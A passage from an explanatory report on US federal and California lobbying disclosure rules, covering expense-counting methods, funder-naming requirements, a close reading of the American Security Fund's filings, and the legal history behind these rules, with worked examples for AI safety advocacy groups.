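- payments to outside firms and contractors
- the part of any membership dues that a trade association spends on lobbying.

The dues count in the quarter when the organisation pays them, so a company that pays a year's dues in January will report more in the first quarter, even if its lobbying stays the same.

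All these figures are estimates. The law requires good faith but sets no special rules for record-keeping, and the Clerk of the U.S. House accepts different methods. One organisation might ask its professional staff to track the share of time they spend lobbying, then apply the average to its whole budget. Another might count the entire cost of its Washington office and add any lobbying costs from elsewhere. The second method is simpler but will produce a higher figure if the Washington staff also do research or talk to the press.

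#### Rounding

A filer with less than $5,000 in lobbying income or expenses for the quarter checks a box instead of giving an amount. Other filers round to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000.

Rounding makes little difference for a large company, but it matters for small groups. A firm that earns $14,000 a quarter from a client reports $10,000 each time, or $40,000 for the year, although it earned $56,000. If the client's payments rise 14 percent to $16,000 a quarter, the firm's reported total doubles to $80,000 for the year, although it earned $64,000.

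A firm that earns $4,500 a quarter reports no amounts at all, and anyone who adds up its figures will miss $18,000 a year.

### The three methods of counting expenses

An organisation that reports its own expenses must tick one of three boxes. Lobbying firms do not have this choice.

- **Method A** uses the LDA's definitions. It covers direct federal lobbying and the work behind it, and leaves out grassroots and state lobbying.
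- **Method B** uses the tax definition for charities, under section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code. It includes grassroots and state lobbying.
- **Method C** uses section 162(e), which prevents businesses from deducting most lobbying costs from their taxable income. It also includes grassroots and state lobbying.

Organisations that use Method B or C cannot subtract grassroots and state lobbying costs to report a federal-only figure, because the Clerk of the U.S. House requires them to report the same total they would report to the IRS. Their reports must therefore include state spending. ProPublica warns that some organisations include money that "doesn't belong in the report", such as spending on state lobbying, but including state spending is a mistake only under Method A.

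The tax code's list of executive officials is shorter, so a group that mainly lobbies federal agencies could report less under Method B or C than under Method A.

#### Which methods a 501(c)(4) may use

A 501(c)(4) group can always use Method A, but it cannot use Method B because section 6033(b)(8) applies only to charities that have made the 501(h) election.

It is less clear whether 501(c)(4) groups can use Method C, which is open to organisations that calculate their lobbying expenses under section 162(e) for tax purposes. The guidance gives businesses and trade associations as examples and does not mention 501(c)(4) groups, but section 162(e) applies to some of them too. If a group's members deduct their dues as a business expense, the group generally has to tell them what share of the dues paid for lobbying, or pay a tax on that share itself. A 501(c)(4) that does these calculations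 should qualify for Method C.

Most AI safety groups depend on nondeductible donations, and the tax rules generally excuse such groups from the calculation. The guidance lets some similarly excused trade associations use Method C, but that exception is for associations whose members are tax-exempt. It may not extend to groups funded by individual donors, so Method A is the safer choice for AI safety groups.

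#### One charity's quarter under Methods A and B

Suppose a charity with a 501(h) election has registered lobbyists. In one quarter it spends $50,000 on lobbying Congress directly, $300,000 on advertisements that urge the public to call their representatives about a bill, and $40,000 on lobbying state legislators.

| Spending | Counted under Method A | Counted under Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying of Congress | $50,000 | $50,000 |
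| Grassroots advertising | $0 | $300,000 |
| State lobbying | $0 | $40,000 |
| Total on the LD-2 | $50,000 | $390,000 |

The total under Method B is almost eight times as high for the same work. The rest of the report would hardly change, because the charity still uses the LDA's definitions when it describes its lobbying of Congress. The form would include no explanation of the other $340,000, and a reader who overlooked the tick beside Method B could easily assume that all $390,000 was spent on lobbying in Washington.

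The advertising would also create a tax problem for the charity. A charity with a 501(h) election owes a 25 percent tax on any grassroots lobbying spending above $250,000 a year, or above a lower limit if its budget is small.

Method A can still include some of the state team's work. If the team does $10,000 of work on a plan that the charity also intends to use with members of Congress, the Method A total rises to $60,000.

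An organisation that chooses B or C must use the same method for every report covering that calendar year, but it can switch in January. If this charity switched from A to B, its reported spending would jump by $340,000 from one quarter to the next, even if its activities stayed the same. Anyone comparing totals over time or between groups should check the method first. For example, a U.S. Senate record (2024) shows that one organisation reported $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024 under Method A. That figure should contain no grassroots advertising or state lobbying, whereas the same amount under Method C could be mostly advertising.

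### Counting the same money twice

When an organisation with its own lobbyists also hires an outside firm, under the rules the firm reports the fee as income and the organisation includes it in its expenses. Adding the two reports' totals therefore counts the fee twice. The organisation's total should normally be the larger of the two.

For 2024, one online database lists $270,000 from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's own reports and $160,000 and $60,000 from two outside firms, and adds them for a total of $490,000. If the Fund followed the guidance, its $270,000 already includes the $220,000 in fees to those firms, and the correct total is $270,000. These amounts are provisional because they come from the database and not directly from the quarterly filings.

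The Fund's reported total of $270,000 may leave out some of the fees it paid to outside firms. If the total includes all $220,000 of those fees, only about $50,000 was left for the Fund's own staff and overheads. That seems low, because the Fund's 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, shows that its executive director alone received $293,975 in pay and benefits. He may have spent little of his time on federal lobbying, though. If the Fund did leave out some fees, the true figure would be between $270,000 and $490,000.

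If the Fund's total for any quarter is lower than the combined income its firms reported, and rounding cannot explain the gap, the Fund has probably left something out. The total should be higher under the rules, but a higher total does not prove that the Fund included every fee.

The Fund's tax return cannot settle the matter. On its Form 990, the Fund reported $501,237 in fees to outsiders for lobbying in 2024. This is close to the database's $490,000 only by coincidence, because the Form 990 figure covers lobbying at every level of government and excludes the Fund's own staff. If the two federal firms received $220,000, about $281,000 went to other outside lobbying. Much of that may have been in California, where the Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 that year, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

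A client with no registered lobbyists of its own files no LD-2, so adding up its firms' reported income is the right way to calculate its lobbying spending. But subcontracting can inflate the sum. If a client pays one firm $50,000 and that firm pays $20,000 of it to a specialist, the first firm reports $50,000 and the specialist reports $20,000, listing its client as "first firm on behalf of client". Adding the two reports gives $70,000, although the client paid only $50,000.

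Trade association dues create a similar overlap, because a member reports the lobbying share of its dues and the association reports spending the same money.

### A close reading of one report

On 20 October, the last day allowed, Allegiance Strategies filed a short and fairly ordinary report on its work for the American Security Fund in the third quarter of 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). It reported $30,000 in income, a rounded figure that could represent anything from about $25,000 to $35,000. It listed one lobbyist, Tyler Deaton, and one issue code, SCI, and reported lobbying both the House and the Senate. It described its client as a "Nonprofit advocating for artificial intelligence safety and biosecurity".

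The expenses and method fields are empty because Allegiance is a lobbying firm. The report lists no affiliated organisations, but a reader would need to check the original registration and earlier updates to be sure there were none.

The description of specific issues looks much more informative. It begins with a general phrase about security in advanced AI research and then lists 23 measures, counting matching House and Senate bills as one. They include the Kids Online Safety Act and bills on election deepfakes, biosecurity and military AI. A reader could conclude that one lobbyist pursued 23 measures in three months for about $30,000.

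That is very unlikely, because 20 of the 23 bills date from the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. Eight have 2023 or 2024 in their titles. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends. Members can introduce them again, but they get new numbers, and the old numbers go to unrelated bills. For example, S. 1409 in the current Congress is not the Kids Online Safety Act.

Only three entries are from the Congress then in session, and all three concern national security: the Chip Security Act; the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, on protecting advanced AI from theft and other threats; and the No Adversarial AI Act, which would restrict federal agencies' use of AI from countries such as China. These are a better guide to what Deaton was working on than the other 20, though he could also have been discussing the ideas in the older bills in the hope of reviving them.

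The most likely explanation is that the firm copied its earlier list and added to it. Its April 2026 report supports this, because it keeps the old bills and adds two new ones at the end. One of the 20 earlier entries was amendment 3139 to a 2024 defence bill. The new report gives the same amendment number but attaches it to a defence bill from the current Congress. Another entry no longer has a title and appears only as "S.3897", though under the guidance filers should not list a bill by number alone.

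A second firm, Uptown Strategies, registered to lobby for the American Security Fund effective August 2025. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Gracey Roskam signed on 14 January 2026, covers work in 2025. It opens with the same general phrase and lists the same 20 measures from the previous Congress, but omits the three newer bills. All 20 had died about seven months before Uptown's registration took effect. The matching text suggests that one firm copied from the other or that both used the client's wording.

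Errors like these can distort research that counts how many organisations lobbied on a bill. A search for the Kids Online Safety Act under its old number would find both firms, even though that version was no longer pending in 2025. For the American Security Fund, the names of the lobbyists and the approximate income are more useful evidence than the long list of bills.

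## When a federal lobbying filing must name a funder

The LDA has one rule for naming domestic funders, section 1603(b)(3) of title 2 of the U.S. Code. Under the text on congress.wiki, a registration must give the name, address and principal place of business of any organisation, other than the client, that meets both of these conditions:

- It contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter, to the registrant or the client, to fund the registrant's lobbying.
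- It actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying.

A filing does not have to name an organisation that meets only one condition, such as a group that helps run a campaign but gives it no money.

The registrant names its affiliated organisations on the LD-1 and reports later changes on the LD-2. It does not have to state how much each one paid or which issues each one worked on.

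The $5,000 threshold does not rise with inflation, unlike the thresholds for registering, and it applies to each quarter separately. An organisation that pays $4,500 every quarter stays under it while giving $18,000 a year, but would exceed it by paying the whole $18,000 in January.

### How the rule became so narrow

Federal law once required much more disclosure. Under the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Harriss* (1954), anyone who raised money to influence legislation had to file quarterly reports naming each person who gave $500 or more. This included individuals, whether or not they had any say in the lobbying.

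Congress repealed the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 in 1995. Under the new rule, as Judge Merrick Garland described it in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), filings had to name only organisations that gave more than $10,000 in six months and that planned, supervised or controlled the lobbying "in whole or in major part". Large associations could avoid naming anyone, because when several members shared the work, no single member had a major part in it. In 2007 Congress changed the amount to $5,000 a quarter and replaced the "major part" test with one of active participation, but it did not restore the general duty to name donors.

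### Active and passive roles

The Clerk of the U.S. House gives examples of each kind of role.

| Active | Passive |
|---|---|
| Helping to choose or hire lobbyists | Giving money or paying dues |
| Setting priorities among legislative issues | Stating a view on priorities in the same way as every other member, for instance in a questionnaire |
| Designing lobbying strategy | Making an occasional informal comment on strategy, with no authority to direct the group |
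| Sitting on a committee responsible for lobbying decisions | Attending a general meeting |
| Taking a leading part in forming a temporary coalition | Receiving reports on legislation, or occasionally answering technical questions |

Whether a board seat counts as active participation depends on what the board does. In one example in the guidance, lobbying is a substantial part of an association's mission, and each of its 20 members pays $20,000 a year towards it. A member whose employee sits on the board is an active participant. In another example, the association has 1,000 members, and its board approves only an overall lobbying budget and leaves the rest to a separate committee. A seat on that board is not active participation. An AI safety group whose board discusses which bills to pursue looks more like the 20-member association.

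Most examples in the guidance involve trade associations and companies, and none involves a grant. Some cases are still clear. A foundation that only reads a proposal, approves it and receives progress reports is passive, while one that makes its grant conditional on hiring a particular lobbying firm is helping to choose lobbyists.

The guidance doesn't settle whether selective funding counts as active participation. For example, a foundation might agree to fund work on only two of the five bills in a group's proposal. This affects the group's priorities, but the foundation may never have discussed strategy with the group. Regular strategy calls between a programme officer and the group's lobbyists are riskier for a funder that wants to stay out of the filings, because the allowance for informal comments covers only occasional ones.

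### Individual donors

The rule does not apply to individuals who give their own money, no matter how much they give or how closely they direct the work. It covers only organisations, and the statute defines an organisation as a person or entity "other than an individual".

The guidance is less precise, describing an affiliated organisation as "any entity" and elsewhere including individuals in its definition of "person or entity". But the guidance cannot widen the statute, and Garland also treated individuals as outside the rule. The manufacturers' association had criticised their exclusion as a gap in the law. The court replied that Congress could reasonably conclude that disclosure burdens individuals more than organisations.

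If an individual donor hires a lobbying firm directly, the donor is the firm's client and the firm must still name them in its filing. If the donor instead gives through a company or family foundation and directs strategy as its officer, the ordinary test applies to the company or foundation, because it is an organisation.

A donor might also use a nonprofit only to pass money to a lobbying firm. When one firm hires another on a client's behalf, the Clerk of the U.S. House expects the filer to name the party that ultimately pays. The Clerk's guidance does not cover nonprofits used this way, but a donor who chose the firm, instructed it and supplied its whole fee would have trouble arguing that the nonprofit was the real client.

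### Grants for general support

The contribution must be "to fund the lobbying activities of the registrant". A grant does not count if the funder restricts it to research and the group spends it only on research unconnected with its lobbying. But many grants carry no such restriction. Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant to ARI, for example, was for general support.

On a narrow reading, "to fund" refers to the funder's purpose, so unrestricted money counts only if the funder meant it for lobbying. The guidance points towards a broader reading. In its example, a parent company sets up a subsidiary with $1 million, and the subsidiary uses the money to pay its staff, including a lobbyist, and rent the lobbyist's office. The Clerk of the U.S. House concludes that the parent has "probably" contributed $5,000 to the lobbying, because contributions can be indirect.

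If the same reasoning applies to grants, a group could use its budget to estimate how much of a grant funds lobbying. A group that spends 10 percent of its budget on federal lobbying would count 10 percent of a general grant as a contribution to lobbying, so any general grant above $50,000 in a quarter would exceed the $5,000 threshold. Neither the statute nor the guidance prescribes this method. The estimate matters only when the funder also actively participates in the lobbying, because the filing need not name a passive funder.

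### The website alternative

A registrant does not have to list an affiliated organisation that the client's public website already names as a member or contributor. The registrant must instead give the web page's address on its registration and update the registration if the page no longer shows the required names.

Pages like ARI's list of supporters and Encode's list of foundations could serve this purpose. But a reader who followed the link would not learn which funders helped run the lobbying, because the page can list active and passive funders together.

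This option is not available for an organisation that plans, supervises or controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part", the test Congress used for the main rule in 1995. The Clerk of the U.S. House generally treats 20 percent control or supervision as a major part but doesn't explain how to measure it. One seat on a five-member committee might be enough, but one seat on a twelve-member committee probably isn't unless the other members usually defer to whoever holds it.

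### Coalitions

When a coalition hires lobbyists, the client is the coalition, not its individual members. This holds even if the coalition has no legal existence or formal name, in which case the registrant must give it a label. The test for other funders also applies to members. In the guidance's example, ten organisations each put $50,000 into a coalition, and one member's vice president belongs to the informal group that directs the coalition's strategy. The filing must name that member, but it need not name a member that only contributed money.

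The rule does not apply if the allies never hire anyone jointly. Suppose three AI safety groups agree on a plan to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, and each sends its own lobbyists to Congress. Each group reports its own work, and none has to disclose that they acted together. The manufacturers' association argued in court that coalitions could easily hide this way, by relying on the lobbyists of one or two members. The court noted that the association had offered no evidence that this was common, and said Congress could revisit the problem if it proved to be common.

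### Foreign funders

Section 1603(b)(4) sets a stricter test for foreign entities. A registration must name a foreign entity that does any of the following:

- owns at least 20 percent of the client or of an affiliated organisation
- directly or indirectly plans, supervises, controls, directs, finances or subsidises the activities of either one, in whole or in major part
- is an affiliate of either one and has a direct interest in the outcome of the lobbying.

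Nonprofits usually have no owners, so the words "finances, or subsidizes" matter most for AI safety groups. Under these words, a foreign funder may have to be named because of its funding alone, even if the money is not for lobbying. The website alternative does not apply. The registration must also state the amount of any contribution above $5,000 that the foreign funder makes to the lobbying, which is never required for a domestic funder.

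An individual can also be a foreign entity, because the LDA uses the definition in the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people abroad as well as organisations. If a philanthropist living in London supplied 40 percent of a group's budget, the group's registration would almost certainly have to name that person, but an American living in California could give the same amount anonymously. It is less clear whether a registration must name a foreign donor who supplies 10 percent. The guidance's 20 percent benchmark also applies to this test, but it refers to control or supervision, not to a share of funding.

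If a covered official asks during a meeting or call, the lobbyist must identify the client, say whether it is foreign, and name certain foreign entities that help fund the lobbying and have a direct interest in its outcome. The lobbyist has no similar duty to name the client's American donors.

### Four AI funders

Suppose a 501(c)(4) AI safety group has its own lobbyists in Washington and four American funders. The table shows how the rule applies to each.

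| Funder | Must the filing name it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation that gives $2 million and stays out of decisions | No | Grant conditions that set the group's lobbying priorities |
| A foundation that gives $2 million and whose officer sits on the lobbying committee | Yes, unless the group uses the website alternative | The officer serves in a personal capacity, or the grant pays only for other work |
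| A wealthy individual who gives $2 million and directs strategy | No | The money comes through a company or foundation, or the individual is the real client |
| A parent charity that pays the group's staff | Unclear | Who supervises the lobbying, and whether the group repays the charity |

The foundation that stays out of decisions does not have to be named in the filing, even if it gives its $2 million expressly for lobbying, because giving money is a passive role. Tax law would discourage a private foundation from making such a grant, but the LDA would not require anyone to report it.

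Participation is easy to establish for the foundation with an officer on the committee, because the guidance lists committee service as an example. It is harder to establish whether the foundation's money funds the lobbying. If the $2 million is for general support, the broader reading would put the foundation's contribution well above $5,000 a quarter. If the grant agreement restricts the money to technical research, the group could argue that the foundation contributes nothing to lobbying. The grant still frees other money for lobbying, but the statute does not mention that kind of indirect help.

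The wealthy individual may have more influence than either foundation, but the filing need not name that person because the rule covers only organisations. The law is clear on this exclusion, which is the largest gap for anyone trying to learn who directs AI lobbying.

The parent charity is the most difficult case. If it pays $60,000 a quarter in salaries for people who lobby on behalf of the 501(c)(4), it has contributed to the lobbying unless the 501(c)(4) reimburses it. Paying salaries does not by itself make the charity an active participant. But if the charity's policy director assigns the lobbyists their tasks as part of the director's job, the charity is an active participant and the filing must name it.

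But one person often runs both organisations. The Clerk of the U.S. House counts an employee's actions as the organisation's only when the employee is acting on its behalf. A shared executive director could therefore claim to have made every lobbying decision on behalf of the 501(c)(4), and an outsider would find it hard to show otherwise. The guidance also describes the LDA's policy as promoting disclosure of the "real parties in interest", which favours naming the charity in a doubtful case. Naming it would have little downside when the connection between the two groups is already public.

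### The constitutional challenge

The manufacturers' association sued in February 2008 to block the 2007 rule. It had more than 11,000 corporate members and kept its full membership list confidential. Hundreds of members gave more than the threshold amount, and the new test would have required the association to name many of them. It argued that the rule was too vaguely worded and violated the First Amendment, which protects speech, association and the right to petition the government.

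#### The precedent

The most important precedent was *Harriss*, which concerned the 1946 law. Prosecutors had charged a Texas farm organisation with failing to report money it raised to influence laws on crop prices, and several individuals with related offences. A lower court threw out the charges and held the law unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three.

The majority saved the law by reading it to cover only those who raised money, had influencing legislation as a main purpose, and meant to do so by communicating directly with Congress. It held that the law, read this narrowly, served a "vital national interest", because members of Congress could not investigate every source of pressure on them and so were entitled to learn the names of hired lobbyists and "who is putting up the money, and how much".

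The dissenters objected mainly that the majority had rewritten a vague criminal law. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not deny that Congress could require disclosure of the real backers of people who claim to represent the public interest.

#### The association's argument and the court's answer

The association said that Congress had aimed the 2007 rule at "stealth coalitions", temporary groups that use harmless-sounding names to conceal who is behind them. It argued that these coalitions could still avoid disclosure, while well-known associations bore the burden. It suggested applying the rule only to groups that had registered within the previous two or three years. It also feared that members linked to lobbying on subjects such as global warming or asbestos would face boycotts, lawsuits and violence.

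A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the association in September 2009. The judges concluded that the rule passed even the strictest constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest, advance it effectively and be narrowly tailored to it. They therefore did not decide how strict a test the Constitution required.

Garland, writing for the panel, relied on *Harriss* to find a compelling interest in disclosure. He rejected the claim that Congress cared only about stealth coalitions, since the text covers "any organization" that meets the thresholds. He reasoned that the rule was plainly effective because the association had sued to avoid the additional disclosure it would require. On tailoring, he reasoned that disclosure restricts lobbying less than direct limits would, and that exempting long-established groups would put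 newcomers at a disadvantage.

The court left room for exceptions. In 1958 the Supreme Court had stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and faced threats when their names became known. The manufacturers' association offered five newspaper articles and a lawsuit as evidence of similar harm, but none of them mentioned it. Its website already named more than 250 members, and it had no evidence that any of them had suffered as a result. An AI safety group seeking an exemption would likewise need evidence of threats or reprisals, and a general fear of criticism would not be enough.

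The court also rejected the vagueness argument, and the rule stayed in force. The Supreme Court had already accepted similar wording in rules that barred federal employees from taking "an active part" in political campaigns. The association complained that it would have to guess whether its members intended their research for use in lobbying. The court agreed that the rule depended on the member's intention, but pointed out that penalties apply only to knowing violations. An association in doubt could also use the website alternative.

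#### Later cases

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues in a brief that the Supreme Court's later decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* made "exacting scrutiny" the standard for laws that compel groups to disclose donors. That standard is demanding, but less so than the strict test the appeals court applied in 2009, so it does not by itself undermine that court's ruling.

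In another case, a nonprofit challenged a state attorney general's subpoena for donor information. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the Supreme Court held that the subpoena burdened the group's rights even before a court had ordered compliance. The group had submitted declarations that the subpoena made donors less likely to give. The ruling makes it easier for a group to bring a challenge, but not necessarily to win one.

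These cases would matter more if Congress tried to bring back a rule like the one from 1946. *Harriss* suggests that Congress could require lobbying groups to name far more donors than they do now. A court today would probably require closer tailoring than the justices did in 1954, especially for small donors with no role in the lobbying.

### How often filings name an affiliated organisation

Few lobbyists say they work with affiliated organisations. For an audit published in June 2026, GAO interviewed the lobbyists behind a sample of 101 quarterly reports, and four said they had done so. Three of them had disclosed this on their registrations, and the fourth had not disclosed it there or in a later report.

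Four cases, with one omission among them, are too few to estimate how often lobbyists break the rule. GAO also had to rely on what the lobbyists told its staff, because no outside source could confirm it. A lobbyist who left an affiliated organisation out of a filing might also not mention it in an interview. The sample included reports from two technology companies, C3.ai and Intel, but none from the six main AI safety groups.

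The U.S. Senate record of the American Security Fund report for the third quarter of 2025 lists no affiliated organisation or foreign entity. If the Fund's sister charity, the American Security Foundation, paid more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and helped to plan it, the lobbying firm would have to name the Foundation or rely on the website alternative. The firm may already have named the Foundation in its September 2023 registration for the Fund.

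## What California requires of groups that lobby on AI bills

California's Political Reform Act covers attempts to influence state bills, the governor's decision to sign or veto them, and rules that state agencies make. It does not cover lobbying of cities and counties, though some have their own rules, as Alliance for Justice's *California Lobbying Disclosure Thresholds* (2023) notes. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) interprets and enforces the act. The Secretary of State registers lobbyists and publishes their reports on the Cal-Access website.

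For AI safety groups, the most important differences between California's rules and the LDA are that a group may have to report what it spends urging the public to contact officials, and that it must file its own reports even if it lobbies only through an outside firm.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 82039*, a lobbyist is anyone who receives at least $2,000 in a calendar month, apart from reasonable travel expenses, to communicate directly with state officials in order to influence legislation or agency decisions. An employee whose "principal duties" are to do this also counts. The FPPC's *Definition of Lobbyist*, a regulation, turns this into two separate tests:

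- A contract lobbyist speaks for someone other than their own employer and earns $2,000 or more in a month for direct communication with officials.
- An in-house lobbyist speaks only for their employer and spends at least one-third of their paid time in a month on direct communication.

The $2,000 figure does not apply to employees. An employee who earns $12,000 a month and spends a fifth of their working time talking to legislators is not a lobbyist, even though a fifth of that salary is $2,400.

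Alliance for Justice (2023) puts one-third of a full-time employee's month at about 45 hours. That looks too low, because a 40-hour week comes to about 173 hours a month, a third of which is about 58. A group that uses the lower figure will err on the side of registering.

Direct communication means talking or writing to an official, answering their questions, or appearing as a witness. Research and preparation count towards the LDA's 20 percent test but not towards California's one-third test. An employee who spends 10 percent of their time meeting officials and 60 percent preparing for those meetings could be a lobbyist under the LDA but not under California's rules.

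Unlike the LDA, which exempts testimony to Congress, California exempts only testimony given to state agencies in open proceedings with a public record. An hour of testimony at a legislative hearing on an AI bill therefore counts towards the one-third threshold.

Time that an employee spends in a meeting as a subject expert does not count towards the one-third if a registered lobbyist retained by the employer also takes part. An AI researcher could therefore accompany the group's lobbyist to meetings every day without becoming a lobbyist, although the group would have to report part of the researcher's pay.

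If a consultant's services include talking to officials and the consultant earns $2,000 or more from a client in a month, the FPPC presumes in an enforcement case that the whole sum was for direct communication. The consultant can rebut this with invoices or time records that show how much was for other work.

A person can become a lobbyist by talking to certain officials, including elected state officials, legislative staff, members and directors of state agencies, and agency staff who make direct recommendations to them. Outside advisers may not be among these officials. The FPPC's *Second Quarter Update 2026* (2026) summarises advice that talking to members of an expert panel convened by the State Water Board could not make anyone a lobbyist, because the members were not officials of this kind. But an organisation that paid staff to influence the panel's recommendations had to treat the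 staff's pay as lobbying spending.

The same reasoning might apply to the working group on frontier AI that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the group was developing a policy framework rather than advising an agency on a decision.

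### Who must register and report

The table shows the main kinds of filer.

| Filer | What makes it one | Registration | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lobbyist | Either of the two tests above | A certification (Form 604), filed through the firm or employer | Form 615 |
| Lobbying firm | Mainly, accepting payment to lobby for others and having a lobbyist | Form 601 | Form 625 |
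| Lobbyist employer with its own lobbyist | Employing at least one in-house lobbyist | Form 603 | Form 635 |
| Lobbyist employer with only an outside firm | Hiring a lobbying firm | Signs an authorisation (Form 602), which the firm files | Form 635 |
| Lobbying coalition | Ten or more members sharing the cost of a lobbyist or firm | As for a lobbyist employer | Form 635, with Form 635-C attached |
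| $5,000 filer | No lobbyist or firm, but $5,000 or more in lobbying payments in a quarter | None | Form 645 |

A self-employed contract lobbyist generally counts as a lobbying firm. A business can also count as one even if it employs nobody who meets the definition of a lobbyist. Under the regulation in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, a business qualifies if it earns $5,000 in a quarter for influencing state decisions on a client's behalf and one of its people communicates directly with officials. For example, a public relations agency that charges an AI group $8,000 for a quarter's work on a bill could qualify if one employee calls a senator's office.

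Federal law has no equivalent of the $5,000 filer. In the earlier worked example, a group spent $64,700 on federal lobbying without having to register. In California, that group would have to report its lobbying payments once they reached $5,000.

Lobbying firms and employers with their own lobbyists must register within ten days of qualifying. A registration lasts for one two-year legislative session. Filers renew in November and December of even-numbered years, so groups that plan to lobby in 2027 are renewing now.

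Quarterly reports are due on 30 April, 31 July, 31 October and 31 January, according to the FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* (2019). Filers must keep their supporting records for five years.

### What the reports contain

The rules for the main report are in another regulation, the FPPC's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*. A lobbyist employer reports:

- how much it paid each lobbying firm, including reimbursed expenses
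- how much it paid its own lobbyists in total
- expenses that benefited officials, such as meals, with each official's name
- contributions of $100 or more to state candidates and officeholders
- all other payments to influence state decisions
- the bills and agency actions on which it lobbied.

The "other payments" section shows much more than a federal report does. A group that pays anyone $2,500 or more in the quarter under this heading must name the recipient and give a code for the purpose, such as A for advertising, P for public affairs work like grassroots campaigns, or R for research and polling. The group reports rent and similar overheads as a lump sum.

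This heading also covers employees who are not lobbyists but spend at least 10 percent of their paid time in a month on lobbying or supporting work. The group reports a proportionate share of their wages. As the regulation is worded, the report names any such employee whose share reaches $2,500, whereas federal reports never name these employees.

California filers do not round amounts to the nearest $10,000. One firm's report for early 2026 lists $4,375 from a client called the Energy Action Fund. A federal report would have shown only that the income was below $5,000.

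#### Payments to urge others to contact officials

The regulation covers payments for "soliciting or urging" other people to communicate with state officials in order to influence a decision. These include payments for advertisements, mass texts, canvassing and bringing members of the public to the Capitol. A group that already files must report these payments, and any other group that spends $5,000 or more on them in a quarter becomes a $5,000 filer.

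This resembles section 220, the federal proposal that the Senate rejected in 2007, but it also reaches advocacy groups that have no lobbyist.

The cost of a regular newsletter to members is exempt, but the extra cost of a special edition about a bill is not. Ordinary overhead is mostly exempt if it would be about the same without the lobbying.

An advertisement that praises AI safety in general but doesn't urge viewers to contact an official is harder to classify. It falls outside the passage on soliciting, but the regulation also covers other expenses that a group would not have had "but for" its lobbying. If the group timed the advertisement to help a particular bill, it would be safer to report the cost.

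#### What is missing

The form does not require filers to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, or to break the money down by bill. Filers may identify a bill by number alone, although the Clerk of the U.S. House considers that inadequate on a federal report. SB 53, for example, included both safety rules and a plan for a public computing cluster, so a university that cared only about the cluster and a company that opposed the safety rules could both have written "SB 53".

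The bill lists in California lobbying reports should be more accurate than some federal ones, because the FPPC tells filers to leave out bills that died before the quarter began and bills they were only monitoring. A California report that followed this rule could not repeat 20 dead bills, as the American Security Fund's federal reports did.

However, the filer lists only bills on which its staff or lobbying firm contacted officials, or on which it directed them to do so. Read literally, this rule would require a group that spent $200,000 on advertisements about an AI bill, but never contacted an official, to report the spending but not the bill.

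A nonprofit's ordinary donors do not appear either, because the form covers payments that the filer makes, not the gifts it receives. (A separate California rule that made charities give their donor lists to the attorney general was struck down in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*.)

A donor who pays for a specific piece of lobbying may have to report it. The duty to report applies to any person who makes $5,000 of lobbying payments in a quarter and, unlike the LDA's rule on affiliated organisations, does not exclude individuals. If someone gives a nonprofit $50,000 expressly for advertisements urging people to call state senators, the gift is arguably a payment "in connection with" urging others to contact officials, and the donor would then have to file Form 645. Most donors give for general support and would not have to file.

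Members of a trade association don't have to include their dues in their California lobbying reports, even if the association spends part of the money on lobbying. This exemption covers the dues Google and Meta pay to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wanted changes to SB 53. Their federal totals, however, should include the share of dues that pays for federal lobbying. The association reports what it spends on lobbying in California but not which members paid for it.

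### When coalition members appear

A lobbying coalition must disclose who funds it. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, defines a coalition as a group of ten or more persons "formed primarily to influence legislative or administrative action", whose members share the cost of a lobbyist or lobbying firm. Trade associations, unions and other genuine membership organisations are not coalitions.

The coalition attaches Form 635-C, the FPPC's *Payments Received by Lobbying Coalitions* (2015), to disclose what its members paid. Under the FPPC's *Reports by Lobbying Coalitions Which Are Lobbyist Employers*, members that file their own reports must name the coalition and state what they paid it in the quarter and since the two-year session began. They also include the payment in their own totals, so adding a coalition's total to its members' totals counts the same money twice. A member with no lobbyist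 becomes a $5,000 filer if it pays the coalition $5,000 or more in a quarter.

California's rule is stricter than the federal one, which lets a coalition leave out an organisation that only contributes money. But it is easy to avoid. Nine AI companies that share a lobbying firm are too few to be a coalition, although each would have to report as a lobbyist employer if it was a client of the firm. The same companies could also form a trade association and pay dues, which are exempt. The three organisations that sponsored SB 53 were not legally a lobbying coalition, however closely they worked together.

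### Why election donors are easier to find

California requires much more disclosure when the money is for an election. An organisation that receives $2,000 or more in a year to support or oppose state candidates or ballot measures becomes a campaign committee and must name everyone who gives it $100 or more. Committees formed mainly for a ballot measure or candidate must also provide a list of their ten largest contributors once they have raised $1 million.

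A nonprofit that spends more than $50,000 from its general funds on California elections in 12 months, or more than $100,000 over four years, generally has to register as a committee. It then names its larger donors, starting with the most recent, until their gifts add up to what it spent.

A 501(c)(4) group that spends $200,000 of its general funds on ads asking viewers to call their senators about an AI bill has to report the spending but not its donors. If the ads instead ask viewers to vote for a ballot measure with the same text, the group has to name enough donors to cover the $200,000.

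### One quarter, worked through

Suppose a 501(c)(4) group supports one AI bill and opposes another between April and June. It has these costs:

- It pays a self-employed contract lobbyist $6,000 a month and reimburses $500 of her travel, for a total of $18,500.
- It employs an analyst at $9,000 a month, who sometimes visits the Capitol to meet legislators' staff.
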